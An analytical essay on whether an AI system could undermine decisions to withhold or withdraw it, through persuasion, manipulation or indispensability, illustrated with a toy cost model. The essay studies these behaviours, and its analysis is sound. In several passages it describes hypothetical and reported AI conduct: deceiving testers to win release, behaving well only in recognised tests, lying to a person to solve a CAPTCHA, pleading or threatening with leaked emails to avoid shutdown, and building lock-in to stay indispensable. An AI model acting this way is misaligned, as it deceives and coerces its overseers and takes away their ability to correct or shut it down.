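# Persuasion and indispensability as threats to decisions about releasing AI systems

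## Why withholding a dangerous system is thought to be a safeguard

People who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe often base part of their confidence on the fact that someone must decide to put a system into use. If tests show that a system is dangerous, its developer can keep it in the laboratory, much as an airline keeps an unsafe plane on the ground. Critics reply that the system may influence the people who decide. It may persuade them, which here means changing what they believe or want, whether by honest argument or by deceit, which is called manipulation. Or it may become indispensable, meaning that they would lose so much revenue, daily work or safety research without it that the prospect affects their decision. A system can become indispensable without misleading anyone.

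### The decision and the people who take it

The deployer is whoever decides whether to put an AI system to use. This is the company that developed the system, an organisation that buys access to it, or a government. The deployer's choice, called the release decision, includes withholding (keeping back a system not yet released) and withdrawal (taking a system away after people have begun to rely on it). Withdrawal is harder because people lose something they already had.

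A developer can withhold a system from the public and still use it internally, for instance to write software or run experiments, so a withheld system may still do harm. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) counted a system as deployed once it leaves development and testing and gains influence on the real world, even if that influence runs entirely through people who follow its instructions. By that standard, a company that relies on a system to write its production software has deployed it, even if no customer has seen it. He adds that the point of deployment is often unclear. OpenAI, for example, first gave a few people access to its language model GPT-3 and then opened a limited interface that it still controlled, so the "release" consisted of several smaller decisions.

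Senior management at the companies that build the most capable AI systems generally makes the final decision on release. Staff supply test results on what a system can do and how it misbehaves, and the large developers have written safety frameworks that set out which precautions certain results call for. Developers usually publish a summary of the tests, called a "system card", with the model. The United States government is mostly not involved in this process. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against broad state limits on releases. They describe pre-release evaluation as a voluntary commitment that companies might soon make, and licences for individual models as something a government would still have to create.

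Most of the dispute concerns misaligned systems, which in at least some situations pursue goals their developers did not intend. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reports in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that some writers define misalignment by a system's goals and others by behaviour that results from faulty objectives. He also points out that the term alone implies little. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned, but nobody would withhold it for that reason. Carlsmith is worried about a much narrower class of systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make plans, and they model the world well enough to understand how power would help those plans. In circumstances they will meet once in use, they would seek power over people in ways nobody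 intended.

### The argument from withholding

Comparisons with other technologies support the argument. Carlsmith notes that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would see people not flying, rather than dying in crashes all the time. The graver the accidents, the more caution we should expect. Likewise, if developers could not give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, the likely result would be unprofitable robot companies rather than many cats killed by robots. Sellers also lose a lot of money when their products fail. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX led to an estimated $20 billion in direct costs and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. When the danger is extreme, the deployers' own lives are at stake, so everyone involved in making a doomsday virus has a strong reason to make sure it never gets out.

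Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Recognition: deployers can tell that a system is dangerous before they release it.
2. Concern: once they can tell, they care enough about the danger to give up what the system offers.
3. Freedom: a deployer who wants to refuse is in a position to refuse.
4. Coverage: enough deployers refuse to keep such systems out of use wherever they could do great harm.

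Treating withholding as a safeguard also assumes that the laboratory is secure. Carlsmith allows for "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its test environment and gains influence without anyone deciding to release it, but he is mainly concerned with systems that people choose to release.

Few people defend all four premises outright, and those who come close tend to hedge. In remarks from 2020 that Carlsmith quotes, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, said that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then have time to work on solutions, and they "presumably or hopefully won't plough ahead creating systems that keep failing". This claim depends on gradual progress, and Garfinkel only presumes or hopes that people who notice a problem will stop. He was also talking about whether to build such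 systems at all, which is decided before whether to release them. The hosts of the podcast Hear This Idea (2023) said he takes existential risk from AI seriously but criticises many of the existing arguments for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a commercial version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They write, "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They expect a constant temptation to hand systems larger tasks from end to end, but they expect the added risk to naturally limit it. Their best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for deploying cautiously, leads the industry on safety. Cruise deployed more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.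 Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny whose final effect on the company is unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor think these differences in safety helped cause the companies' commercial results.

That may well be right for cars, but the sample is only four companies in an industry where anyone can see a crash and trace it to the vehicle. Cruise's loss of its licence also shows what a regulator can do to a company, not that companies restrain themselves. The two authors give counterexamples themselves. Social media companies have arguably underemphasised safety in their recommendation algorithms, and the market did not correct them, partly because researchers still dispute which harms the algorithms cause. The authors also list industries, including meatpacking, mining and steamboats, in which firms cut corners on safety as long as others bore the consequences, until regulation changed the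 incentives. They leave military AI out of their analysis. They also say their optimism about accidents could be wrong if the competitive gains from AI are exceptional, if a reckless deployer is large enough to do enormous damage before it goes bankrupt, or if an AI agent escapes from an obscure deployer and copies itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the premise that withholding a dangerous system is a safeguard, with regulation to reinforce it. But they place the main defence against both misuse and misalignment downstream of the model, in hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity.

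Thorstad has another reason for optimism, which does not depend on the safeguard working. He doubts that developers will build and deploy systems so badly misaligned that they would disempower humanity to achieve their goals. Early worries, he argues, assumed that engineers would have to write a goal into a machine as a crude instruction, whereas language models show a good grasp of moral considerations. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. It declined and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange shows that the model can work out the right answer. It is weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do, because such a system could know the right answer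 and still have other aims, and Thorstad grants that a system that aimed to disempower people would be unlikely to reveal it. If he is right about the systems, the release decision will seldom have to stop anything terrible.

### What deployers weigh

Carlsmith accepts much of the argument from withholding. He does not expect anyone to deliberately release a misaligned system that is obviously useless. A system that cannot follow instructions sensibly, or that tries to hack its own reward signal at the first opportunity, has little commercial value, and even incautious companies will test extensively before they launch. He worries instead about systems that perform well and look safe but would seek power in some situation that the tests did not include. He presents the broader case for catastrophe as a chain of uncertain steps, to which he gave about a 5 per cent chance by 2070 when he published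 it, and more than 10 per cent a year later.

Carlsmith's account and the commercial version of the argument are partly about different systems. Buyers punish "error prone" systems because they do their job badly, but the systems Carlsmith describes do the job well.

To explain why anyone would release a dangerous system, he supposes that a system is in fact misaligned and asks what its deployers would consider. He treats them as a single mind for simplicity, while noting that real organisations contain many opinions. Their decision depends partly on whether they believe the system is safe. That belief depends on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tools are, how closely the tests resemble the conditions of use, whether the system has deceived its testers, their past experience with such problems, and how well they reason in general. The decision also depends on what they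 stand to gain or lose. Their reasons to release the system include profit, power, prestige, the hope of curing diseases, the excitement of discovery and the fear that a competitor will get there first. Their reasons not to include the risk that an unreliable product will fail in the market, legal and reputational damage, danger to themselves and their families, and concern for everyone else.

Deployers consider what release would bring if the system is safe and what it would bring if it is not. They weight each outcome by how likely they think it is, then compare the result with the alternatives of more testing, retraining, or scrapping the project. Carlsmith calls this a toy model and does not claim that anyone does the calculation explicitly.

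Withholding a dangerous system depends on deployers recognizing the danger and being concerned enough to act on it. Recognition fails when deployers falsely believe a system is safe, and they may then release it even if they care a great deal about danger. Concern can be too weak to prevent a release even when their beliefs are accurate, because a system that will seek power later can still earn money or solve problems now. Deployers may knowingly release a misaligned system if they expect to contain the trouble when it comes, or expect it to stay small or arise only in rare circumstances.

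Competition can limit a company's freedom to withhold a dangerous system. A company that would spend longer on safety if its position were secure may cut that time short to keep up, and its rivals may do the same. Each round leaves every company to choose between taking more risk and leaving the race. This is not inevitable. Carlsmith notes that drug companies also compete fiercely, but liability and regulation seem to have kept them from a race to the bottom on safety. Fear for one's own life is less of a restraint than it appears, because the risk from any single release may be small even when the combined risk from many releases is grave. People have also knowingly accepted some risk of death for power, glory or scientific discovery.

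Coverage looks like the most fragile premise. Without active efforts to prevent it, more and more organisations will be able to build systems of a given power, and they will differ in caution, appetite for risk and the laws that bind them. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the value of a prize tends to win the auction. With enough deployers, somebody will think the system safer than it is. Those who spend least on safety may also advance fastest, so the least careful organisations could end up with the most powerful systems.

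Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute further weakens the case for this safeguard. They argue that governments cannot keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, and they estimate that publicly available systems trail the frontier by a few months at most. They are writing about misuse by criminals and hostile states, and their point does not automatically apply to misalignment, because a rival's equally capable system need not share the first one's misaligned goals. It does apply if the methods that everyone uses to train such systems tend to produce the same fault. One developer's refusal would then delay the danger by months, unless the others also refused. Those months have some value, and the essay allows that they could give defenders time to prepare.

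### The pull of usefulness

Carlsmith uses a story about chimpanzees to illustrate the attraction of a useful but untrustworthy system. Scientists genetically engineer a species of chimpanzee that is far more intelligent than humans. They confine the chimps to a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for low-stakes intellectual work. Given the right incentives, the chimps can produce vaccine designs, clean energy prototypes, cures for cancer, and winning military, political or business strategies. They do not care about helping people as such, and some of them would take power for themselves if it got them more food and entertainment.

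If a new pandemic then broke out, everyone would know that the chimps could quickly design a vaccine, and the pressure to let them would be strong. Others would want their help with a senate race or a business plan, and whoever declined it would lose the election or fall behind. Even if the chimps cooperated sincerely at first, each new use would change their circumstances, and some of those changes would give them a reason to seize control.

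People in the story know, or strongly suspect, that the animals are dangerous, but they use them because parents are dying of cancer and rival nations are gaining strength. The objection therefore challenges concern rather than recognition, because deployers can see the danger but the benefits outweigh it. Where refusal would ruin a company or lose a war, the objection also challenges freedom, since a right to refuse is worth little to someone who cannot survive using it.

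A sceptic can contest some of the analogy's assumptions. The chimps deliver reliable cures while remaining untrustworthy in other respects, but someone who expects poor control to show up as errors will doubt that reliability and trustworthiness can be separated so cleanly. The story also includes no other source of cures. If a safer system could do the same work, deployers would lose little by rejecting the dangerous one. Carlsmith does not rule that out, but his central worry is that developers will find it substantially easier to build systems that look attractive than systems that deserve trust. The strength of the temptation to deploy a dangerous system depends heavily on whether he is right.

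Carlsmith compares AI to climate change as part of his answer to Garfinkel. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments took up the subject at a high level in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Emissions continued even though people recognized the problem, or at least did not miss it for long. Carlsmith admits that the cases differ, since harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source. A deployer who expects to suffer personally and soon has a better reason to stop than emitters had.

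### Systems that mislead their testers

Carlsmith also considers systems that work to get themselves released. Release would give a misaligned system with long-term objectives more influence to pursue them. If the system understands its situation, it has reason to find out what its testers are looking for, behave accordingly, show the abilities they want, and convince them that its goals match theirs. It would even have reason to appeal to their conscience about how they treat it, whether or not the appeal had merit. Humans will know that this can happen, and will probably catch clumsy versions in weaker systems first. Carlsmith doubts that this is much comfort, because parents who easily spot small children's lies do much worse with adults cleverer than themselves.

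He had only rudimentary examples to offer in 2021. In one, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast the digital organisms in a simulation replicated. After each mutation, his program paused the organism, measured its replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating while they were in it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to perform, only some of the time, the tasks that sped up replication, so some of them passed the test. The organisms had no notion of Ofria, but deleting those that failed the test favoured any behaviour that avoided failure, and fast replicators stayed in the population.

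Another part of Carlsmith's reply to Garfinkel relies on the same mechanism. If developers penalise a system for the lies they catch, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. Early warnings could then become rarer as systems became more capable, even if the underlying problem remained, and developers might mistake the lack of warnings for success. Carlsmith does not claim that deployers will be fooled, since other AI systems might help expose deceptive ones and detection methods may improve.

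A dangerous system can be hard to recognize even when it is not deceiving anyone. Testers cannot try every situation a system will meet, especially in a fast-changing world and when they do not understand how the system works, so a sincere system can pass every test and still go wrong later.

Usefulness and deception can overlap, because a system that aims at its own release has a strong reason to display what its deployers value. An impressive test result can therefore be both a real benefit and part of a strategy. The objections are still distinct, because deception keeps deployers from recognizing the danger, while usefulness tempts them to release the system even if they recognize it. A perfect lie detector would help deployers recognize a dangerous system, but the people who wanted the chimpanzees' vaccine would be just as tempted, since nobody had lied to them. A deployer who would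 give up any amount of profit to prevent a disaster will still release a system that has fooled its testers, because the deployer believes it is safe.

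## How persuasion differs from indispensability

Persuasion changes what deployers believe or want, while indispensability means they would lose more by refusing to use the system. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients the doctors see first. Its managers know the system is unsafe, but they would have to close two wards without it. Nobody has misled them, and they will go on using it until they have more nurses or a different system.

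The distinction between persuasion and indispensability is seldom so clear in real cases. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s about where persuasion becomes manipulation and where manipulation becomes coercion. Some of the influences they find hardest to classify, such as openly making refusal unpleasant, fall between changing what a person thinks and changing the consequences of their choice.

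### Honest persuasion and manipulation

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines rational persuasion as influencing people by appealing to their rational faculties, for instance by giving them reasons. An assistant does this when it gets a user to exercise by explaining the benefits for the heart. The paper, written mostly by people who work at Google, treats such persuasion as generally unproblematic because it respects people's capacity to decide for themselves. In a release decision, a system persuades honestly when it gives deployers accurate evidence and sound reasons, whether for or against release.

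Persuasion can happen without anyone intending it. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. They leave out intent because it is hard to know whether a system has any. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job in 2022 was to check whether the company's conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that the model was sentient, though Google had never wanted it to suggest this to him.

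Manipulation is harder to define. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. Argument has failed, so he might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, lead her to doubt her own judgement, or threaten to sulk if she refuses. Any of these tactics could reasonably be called manipulation, but they have no obvious element in common. Noggle sorts most theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

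Taken literally, bypassing reason means something like subliminal advertising as popularly imagined. By that standard Irving does not manipulate Tonya, because she still deliberates. In a more influential account, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This definition fits misdirection and gaslighting well, but not a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. Susser and his co-authors think the deepest harm is to people's autonomy. A reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that manipulation can succeed on a person who remains fully autonomous. If so, a company's board could be competent and independent and still have been manipulated.

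On the trickery view, manipulators induce a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misplaced guilt or too much attention to the wrong thing. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello. Nagging is a problem for this view too, because the parent who finally buys the phone need not believe or feel anything unwarranted. Pressure theories explain nagging more easily. In one standard example, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient, intimidated but not convinced, takes it. Their proponents place manipulation between rational persuasion, which involves no pressure, and coercion, which involves the most.

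Noggle proposed in 2025 that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. In his account, trickery leads people to a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure leads them to act against their better judgement. He admits that the claim about pressure may not convince everyone. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen denies that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture manipulation.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adapts this literature to machines and describes manipulation by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. Developers train many chatbots to give answers that human raters approve of, so a confident tone may earn approval even when the answer is wrong. A system may still fail to act on an incentive because it lacks data or ability. Carroll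 and his colleagues use "intent" for systems that reliably act on one. They mean only that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they make no claim about whether it has a mind. Gabriel and colleagues mention a chatbot that needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. It reasoned, out of the person's sight, that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

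Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts it as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. Harm is hard to use in a definition of manipulation because people disagree politically about which changes in belief are harmful. Researchers have not agreed on a definition since. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises covertness and adds that the objective must also be hidden from the user.

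A person can manipulate someone by saying only true things. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes that really happened. Whether a falsehood can be free of manipulation depends on whose standards count. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, discusses Noggle's earlier influencer-centred theory. Under theories of that type, a system that overstated its own safety because its self-assessment was wrong would not be manipulating anyone, but it might be under theories based only on whether the resulting belief is faulty.

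Unlike honest persuasion, manipulation deceives deployers or bypasses their judgement. It includes trickery and hidden influence. Pressure counts as manipulation only in some cases. Wearing deployers down with guilt bypasses their judgement, whereas attaching serious consequences to refusal gives them something real to weigh.

### Coercion and need

The philosopher Joseph Raz held that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options unchanged but corrupts how the person chooses among them. Carroll and colleagues, following Allen Wood, describe coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one. They point out that the victim can still decide well, since handing over your wallet at gunpoint is a rational decision. Carroll and colleagues also argue that people who know about an influence are persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. These two categories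 don't cover the parent of the nagging teenager, who knows about the influence and may give in without really agreeing, despite having an alternative.

Indispensability, like coercion, affects decisions through the options people have. The hospital managers who keep an unsafe system may reason faultlessly about those options. Coercion also involves somebody who creates or threatens a loss to get their way. Gabriel and colleagues use a case about exploitation that shows the difference. A traveller dying of thirst in the desert meets someone with plenty of water. The traveller's thirst makes the water indispensable before either of them speaks, whether or not the owner takes advantage of it. If the owner charges an outrageous price, that is exploitation, even though the traveller is better off for buying. If the owner threatened to pour the water into the sand unless the traveller signed over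 his house, that would look more like coercion.

A system is indispensable when the burden of giving it up is large enough to shape the decision. That is a lower bar than coercion, which some philosophers reserve for incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. The burden usually has two parts. Deployers lose whatever the system did better than its best alternative for as long as they go without it, and they face the one-off work of rewriting software, retraining staff and moving records. Nobody has to switch away from a system that has not been used yet, but its promised benefits can still be very hard to refuse, as with the vaccine in Carlsmith's chimpanzee story.

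### The full-information test

One way to tell manipulation from indispensability is to imagine that the deployers knew everything relevant about the system, including its goals, its faults and how it had tried to influence them. If they would then decide differently, their actual decision rested on ignorance. If they would decide the same way, either they have good reasons or they are swayed by what they would lose by refusing. The philosopher Alan Strudler proposed something similar in 2005, writing that manipulation changes people's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because they are unaware of it.

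Deployers who understand an AI system may keep it because they have good reasons to think it harmless or because giving it up would be too hard, so their knowledge alone doesn't show which is true. The difference would show if a harmless, equally useful replacement became available tomorrow and switching took no money or effort. Deployers who thought the old system dangerous and kept it only because they needed it would switch at once, while those who sincerely thought it harmless would see little reason to.

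The full-information test misses influences that people are aware of. Someone who gives in to nagging, a guilt trip or emotional blackmail often knows what the other person is doing, so there is no missing fact to supply. Some hidden influences also work on people who have the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90 per cent survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die, although both figures give them the same information. Telling them about the effect might weaken it, but Gabriel and colleagues note that people can know about an influence without knowing how it affects them.

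The test can also suggest manipulation where there was none. If a system has a fault that nobody could have found, full information would change the deployers' minds even though no one misled them. Failing the test therefore shows that the deployers made a mistake, but whether the system manipulated them into it also depends on incentives and intent. Carroll and colleagues describe one approach, which is to observe how the system behaves when circumstances change. If it adjusts its behaviour in ways that keep or increase its influence over a person, its conduct looks planned, whereas if it carries on as before and loses influence, the earlier effect was more likely an accident.

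Influence on what people want causes more trouble than influence on what they believe. Suppose that months of conversation with a system have led a research director to care more about discovery and less about accidents. Even if she is given every fact, she will still choose release, because she judges the facts by her altered values. Asking what her earlier self would have chosen doesn't settle the matter, since people often change their values for the better. Carroll and his co-authors discuss comparing the change with how a person would have developed without the system. For recommendation algorithms, nobody agrees what "without the system" means, since the person might have used a competitor's product or none at all. People could also be asked in advance what changes they want, and afterwards whether they approve of the changes they got. But the director may well approve because her values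 have changed.

A system might deceive its deployers about its safety when they would have released it anyway for the revenue. The decision then passes the test, even though the system tried to manipulate them. Deployers can also exaggerate their own dependence. A company may believe that it cannot replace a system when a cheaper one would do the job within a week. Its supposed need is then a false belief that information will correct. If the system planted that belief, it manipulated the company, even if the managers talk about costs.

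### Emerson on power and dependence

The best-known theory of how need turns into power comes from the sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*. He objected to describing people or groups as powerful without saying over whom, since one person may dominate a second and defer to a third. He treated power as a property of a relationship and derived it from dependence:

*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A)

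A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could potentially overcome. It equals B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B values the things A helps B get and falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere. Emerson insisted on counting the drawbacks of the alternatives. If another employer would hire you, you depend much less on your present one when the new job is around the corner than when it means a long commute. Emerson gave no exact formula for combining the two factors because he thought only evidence could settle it.

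Scarcity can matter as much as importance. Emerson asked whether a baseball team values its pitcher above its centre fielder because pitching contributes more or because good pitchers are harder to find. He suspected that availability was decisive in how groups rank such roles. By the same logic, an AI system that does dull accounting but is hard to replace may give its deployers less freedom than a brilliant one with three competitors.

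Emerson illustrated the effect of alternatives with two children, A and B, who are each other's only playmates and take turns fairly. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. Neither A nor B has changed, but A now has another playmate, and Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B. If B and C also became friends, the balance would return. The weaker party can also restore the balance by losing interest in what the stronger one offers, by giving the stronger one status or some other reward so that it values the relationship more, or by joining with others, as workers do in a union.

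Emerson argued that when two parties depend on each other, each has power over the other, and these powers do not cancel out. A deployer may depend heavily on an AI system even if it can shut the system down immediately. Emerson was writing about people and groups, and he located power in control over what the other party values. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, describes a related theory of organisations in which outsiders who control critical resources influence what managers decide and which matters they never bring to a decision. Applying either theory to an AI system also requires asking whether the system controls the supply of what it provides, because a system may supply something valuable without that control. When a bank's customers depend on a model that cannot refuse to work, the power over them belongs mainly to the bank, which in turn depends on the developer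 that could cut off its access.

Emerson's theory includes a process he called cost reduction, which blurs the line between persuasion and indispensability. People who keep having to meet the demands of someone they depend on may change their values so that meeting the demands hurts less. His dated example is a young woman with a strict upbringing who badly wants to go on dates and gradually relaxes her moral views to keep seeing a man who presses her for more. She still depends on him, so he can make new demands. Similarly, staff at a company that cannot do without a risky system might begin by tolerating the risk, and after a year sincerely think it small. Their beliefs and wants could change in this way without the system arguing for anything. The influence would still come from the company's dependence on the system, and an argument about the risk may achieve little until the company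 depends on it less.

### Power or luck

Emerson thought that power exists even when nobody uses it, but becomes visible only when one party makes a demand and the other resists. An indispensable AI system may never make a demand and may stay in use simply because its users need it. Political theorists have long disputed whether to call that power.

According to *power and luck* (2012), Brian Barry's article "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?" defined power as a person's ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction the person desires. Luck, in his sense, is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much that probability increases if you do try. Suppose a company is 90 per cent likely to keep a system that makes no effort to stay, and 95 per cent likely to keep it if it tries to stay. If the system wants to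 stay, its luck is 0.90 and its decisiveness is 0.05, so almost all its success comes from the company's need for it.

A high rate of success is therefore little evidence of power. Barry also wrote that power is the ability to overcome resistance, whether or not any occurs. If the company turned against the system, the system might have little chance of staying whatever it did, or it might be able to persuade the board to keep it. Nobody can tell which would happen from the years when it met no resistance.

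Keith Dowding built on Barry's distinction by arguing that some groups are systematically lucky, because the way society works regularly gives them what they want without any effort. In an interview with Zan Boag, he said that people may describe someone who gets a great deal as powerful when that person has very few resources and is just lucky. An AI system would be systematically lucky in this sense if it had a goal of remaining in use and its customers happened to need it.

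Critics of this approach reply that the most powerful actors do not need to try to get their way, because others adjust to them in advance. In *Capitalists rule ok?*, Barry himself argued that the reasons for denying that owners of capital have power over governments would also imply that voters have none. Politicians court voters long before an election, and we would hardly say that voters get what they want only by luck.

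Politicians anticipate what voters want because voters can vote them out. An AI system that could slow down, refuse tasks or do worse work when it disliked a decision would have a comparable hold over its deployers, who might give way before it did anything. A system that works equally well whatever they decide has no such hold, so if it wants to stay in use and they keep it, it is only lucky.

Luck weakens the release decision as a safeguard as much as power does, because managers who cannot do without the system keep it either way. But if deployers start to look for a substitute, a system with some power and the goal of staying in use may interfere with the search, whereas one that has only been lucky will lose its position.

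### Hard cases

An AI system could work well in order to be released, as Carlsmith feared a misaligned one might. If deployers cannot get equally good work elsewhere, the system becomes harder to do without. Its performance also persuades them, because it is evidence of how the system will behave later. A hidden motive alone does not make this persuasion manipulation in the narrower sense. Job candidates dress up to make a good impression, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it odd to call that manipulative, although their clothes are weak evidence of how they usually dress. If the system would work just as well after release, the deployers have learned something true. If it behaves well only because it recognises the test, it manipulates them, however useful the work is. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* would set a stricter standard, under which covertly steering people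 towards a hidden objective is manipulation even when the work is good.

A system that truthfully reports what its withdrawal would cost is honestly persuading deployers of its own indispensability. The report changes what deployers believe, but the cost would exist without it, and they would make the same decision if they learned the figures from their accountants. The system can still manipulate them by omission, for example by listing every contract they would lose but leaving out a rival product that could save most of those contracts. Gabriel and colleagues point out that disclosure supports rational persuasion only if it is full and not selective.

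Pleading is persuasion because it tries to change what deployers want without changing the consequences of refusing. It is harder to tell whether a plea is honest. Asking someone to imagine being in your place is an ordinary moral appeal that philosophers do not generally regard as manipulative, whereas a guilt trip produces guilt that the facts do not warrant. If a system begged its deployers not to shut it down, the appeal would be fair if shutdown would harm the system, but would exploit their sympathy if the system had no interests to harm. The full-information test can distinguish these cases only if "everything relevant" includes whether the system has interests, which nobody currently knows how to establish.

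Threats differ from both persuasion and indispensability. A system that threatens to publish its deployers' private emails unless they keep it running is coercing them. Like indispensability, the threat makes refusal worse for the deployers, but the system creates that harm on purpose. A threat also works only if the deployers believe it. If the system doesn't have the emails, it is manipulating the deployers with a false belief, and they would ignore the threat if they knew. If it does have the emails, knowing the truth doesn't remove the threat. A system might also use its deployers' dependence to coerce them, by threatening to stop doing work that they cannot replace. In Emerson's terms, it is then testing how much resistance its power can overcome. The hospital with the two wards would be much more vulnerable to that threat than a hospital with a spare system.

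Users' fondness for a system affects users and deployers differently. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot originally created by Microsoft and optimised for long conversations. According to an in-house study, its sessions average 23 conversational turns, compared with nine for text messages between people. Users who grow attached to such a system want to keep it, so it has influenced them. If it did so through flattery or by exploiting their loneliness, it has manipulated them. The company's managers may feel no attachment, but they face the prospect of angry customers and cancelled subscriptions, like those OpenAI faced when it tried to retire GPT-4o. This makes the system harder for them to do without, even if they know exactly how the attachment arose. Affection acts on the release decision as persuasion only when the people deciding are fond of the system themselves.

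An AI system can make itself indispensable by writing software that only it can maintain, storing records in a format that no other product reads, or taking over so many tasks that staff forget how to do them. In Emerson's terms, it lowers the availability of alternatives. If it does this in order to stay in use, its position is no longer luck in Barry's sense, because it has tried and succeeded. If the same lock-in is a side effect of ordinary work, the deployers will later find it just as hard to replace the system, but the system has not exercised power over them.

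A system that conceals what it is doing can influence its deployers through both persuasion and indispensability. Suppose it hides its behavior for two years, and the deployers would have stopped it in the first month had they known. Their early decisions to continue fail the full-information test. By the time they find out, replacing the system would take a year and cost more than they can afford, so they keep it. That last decision passes the test because they made it knowing everything. Applying the test only to that decision would miss the manipulation that made the system so hard to replace, so one has to apply it to each earlier point at which the deployers could still have easily stopped using the system.

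## How each kind of influence changes the decision

In the terms of Carlsmith's account, persuasion mainly changes what deployers believe about a system, and indispensability changes what they stand to gain or lose by using it. A small model with invented numbers shows how much difference each can make. It has four quantities:

- *p*, the probability, in the deployers' opinion, that the system is dangerous
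- *L*, the loss if it is
- *B*, the benefit of using the system over the best alternative
- *C*, the switching cost, which deployers pay once if they move to that alternative after release

All amounts are in the same unit and cover the whole period for which the deployers expect to use the system. Before release nobody has to switch away from anything, so they release the system if its benefit exceeds the expected loss:

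*B* > *pL*

Once the system is in use, giving it up means losing *B* and paying *C* as well, so they keep it if

*B* + *C* > *pL*

The economist Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, starts from the same release rule but asks what is best for society as a whole. Dividing by *L* shows that deployers will accept a probability of danger of up to *B*/*L* before release and (*B* + *C*)/*L* afterwards. A system can lower *p* by persuading deployers that it is safe, and can raise the limit on *p* by becoming hard to do without.

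### One system from release to audit

Let *L* be 1000 and *B* be 20. The deployers will release the system only if they think the chance of danger is below 2 per cent. They estimate it at 1 per cent, so the expected loss is 10 and they release the system. Later, new evidence raises their estimate to 5 per cent. If nobody depends on the system yet, *C* is close to zero and the expected loss of 50 is more than twice the benefit, so they withdraw it. They would keep it in use only if they were persuaded to lower their estimate below 2 per cent again.

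Now suppose that by the time the evidence arrives, staff have let their older tools decay. The best alternative is now worse, so *B* has risen to 40, and moving to it would mean a loss of 30. The deployers will keep the system at any probability below 7 per cent. If honest auditors report 5 per cent and everyone believes them, the deployers will still keep it.

The two influences also reinforce each other. If the evidence supports a probability of 10 per cent, the expected loss is 100, and well-informed deployers withdraw the system even though they lose 70 by leaving. To keep it in use, someone would have to convince them that the probability is below 7 per cent, whereas without dependence it would have to be below 2. Managers might accept that their auditors were somewhat pessimistic when they would never accept that the auditors were wrong by a factor of five.

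These results depend on why *B* rose. In the example, it rose because the alternatives got worse, which doesn't affect *L*. If *B* doubles because the system has become more capable, the harm it could do may double too. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that damage grows in proportion to what a technology can do. With *L* at 2000, the limit after release is 3.5 per cent, so an audit result of 5 per cent again leads to withdrawal.

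### When other people bear most of the loss

The limits so far assume that the deployers bear the whole loss. If they bear only a tenth of it, and customers and strangers bear the rest, their own *L* is 100 and every limit is ten times as high.

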